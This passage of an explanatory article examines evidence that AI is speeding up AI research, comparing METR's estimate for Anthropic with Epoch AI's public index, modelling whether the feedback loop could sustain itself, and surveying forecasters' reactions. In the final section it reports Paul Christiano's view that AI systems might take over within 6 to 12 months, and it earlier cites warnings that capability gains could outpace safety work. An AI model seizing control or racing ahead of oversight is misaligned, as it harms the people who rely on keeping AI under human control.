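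The company then prepared to sell shares to the public. In its October prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, it warned that using AI for research might make its models advance faster than its safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. In an amended filing a few days before METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

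Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over one they left out, so the word "may" is not strong evidence. But this warning is more specific than most, and it came only weeks after the company had found no sustained doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

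These statements can be true without a sudden change inside the company. A doubling has to last for some time before it counts as sustained. Anthropic also finished training more models between August and October, so an estimate slightly below 2 in the summer could easily have reached 2 by the autumn.

### The public index

Epoch AI's public index shows much steadier progress. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Neither figure suggests anything like a doubling after October 2025.

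The public index and METR's result could both be right, because Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, while METR followed one company. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year, and Anthropic starts a year 10 points behind the leader and ends it level. Anthropic would have gained 25 points and would appear to be improving 1.7 times as fast as the leader, even though the best score rose at its usual rate.

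METR also repeated its analysis with models from all developers and found a speed-up of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high for Anthropic. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies, which would suggest that the other companies' scores are a poor guide and that 1.4 might be too low.

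The indexes also differ in their coverage of unreleased models, because a public index can include only models that outsiders can test. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer than before, public scores will fall further behind those models, and an acceleration inside the companies would show up late. METR's version also uses Anthropic's choice of tests, so a one-point gain need not represent the same improvement on both indexes.

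Epoch's acceleration began around April 2024, and METR's baseline period began in March 2024. METR therefore found a further speed-up compared with a period when progress was already fast by Epoch's measure, at least for the industry as a whole.

The public index is good evidence that the best released models across the industry were not improving twice as fast by September. It is much weaker evidence about progress inside Anthropic. Naam's argument also implies that AI's contribution could be growing even while the index is steady.

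### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would do so only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

The 15% follows from their assumption that r, the returns to research effort, is 1. Doubling the effort then adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be equivalent to another doubling of research effort, or roughly 15% per point, compounded continuously.

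Based on reports of how much more productive AI makes engineers, they estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, 4.5 points make research about 1.5 times as productive, which is less than the doubling needed for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. But the effect has been growing, and they say it could cross that threshold in the near future.

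Both percentages are uncertain. The threshold is roughly 15% divided by r, so it would rise to about 19% if r were 0.8 and fall to about 7% if r were 2.1. Published estimates of r allow either value, and at 2.1 an effect of 9% would already exceed the threshold.

The 9% depends on the same kind of reports that METR and Redwood Research distrust. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true number is lower. Engineering is only part of research, so a company with much faster engineers may still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation tentative and say the uncertainty in both the data and the model is vast.

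A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If new staff and chips produce one doubling of efficiency, the resulting improvement in AI produces another 0.6 of a doubling, which produces another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. If outside inputs grow steadily, the pace of progress would eventually level off at 2.5 times what it would be without feedback.

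By the same arithmetic, a loop with half the necessary strength would eventually double the pace. So METR's result doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining, since a loop well short of that could produce it. The full effect takes many rounds to build up, though, so a doubling within a year or so might mean the loop has more than half the necessary strength. The speed-up becomes very large as the loop approaches the threshold, reaching tenfold at 90% of the necessary strength.

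Naam uses the same model but thinks the loop is much weaker. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. With their threshold of 15%, his estimate corresponds to a return of 1.5% to 3% a point.

He relies partly on OpenAI's data on real research tasks, in which agents still needed a lot of human help. These data are probably a better guide than surveys to what agents can finish alone, but they may understate the value of agents that help a person through a task. Most of the speed-up at Anthropic seems to have come from that kind of help.

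If Naam is right, feedback would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's low figure implied an AI contribution of 1.2, so his view fits the bottom of METR's range but not its central estimate.

Naam argued in late September that nobody could see any acceleration. METR's report weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic. It does less to weaken his arguments that progress is getting harder and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, because Anthropic's resources were growing very quickly. Naam also wrote that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needed better data.

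METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

### How forecasters reacted

Several forecasters moved their predictions earlier after METR's report. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes revisions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Patel, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Christiano said that very rapid progress could come very soon and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

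Mowshowitz thought most of the changes were in the right direction but some people were overreacting. He disagreed with the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a superintelligent system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody acted to slow progress and nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

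He also thought that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much of what METR reported. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, his forecast was much too low.

Some of the new forecasts extrapolate from Anthropic's index. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd calculated that Claude would be leading research at Anthropic by the middle of 2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. But very different curves fit the two published values. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August. If it follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of Claude leading a piece of work grow by the same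 factor every six months, it is above 90% in February. The rise could also slow long before the share reaches any of these levels if the easiest work went to Claude first.

The forecasters' agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them were reacting to the same report. They couldn't see the redacted evidence either. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.
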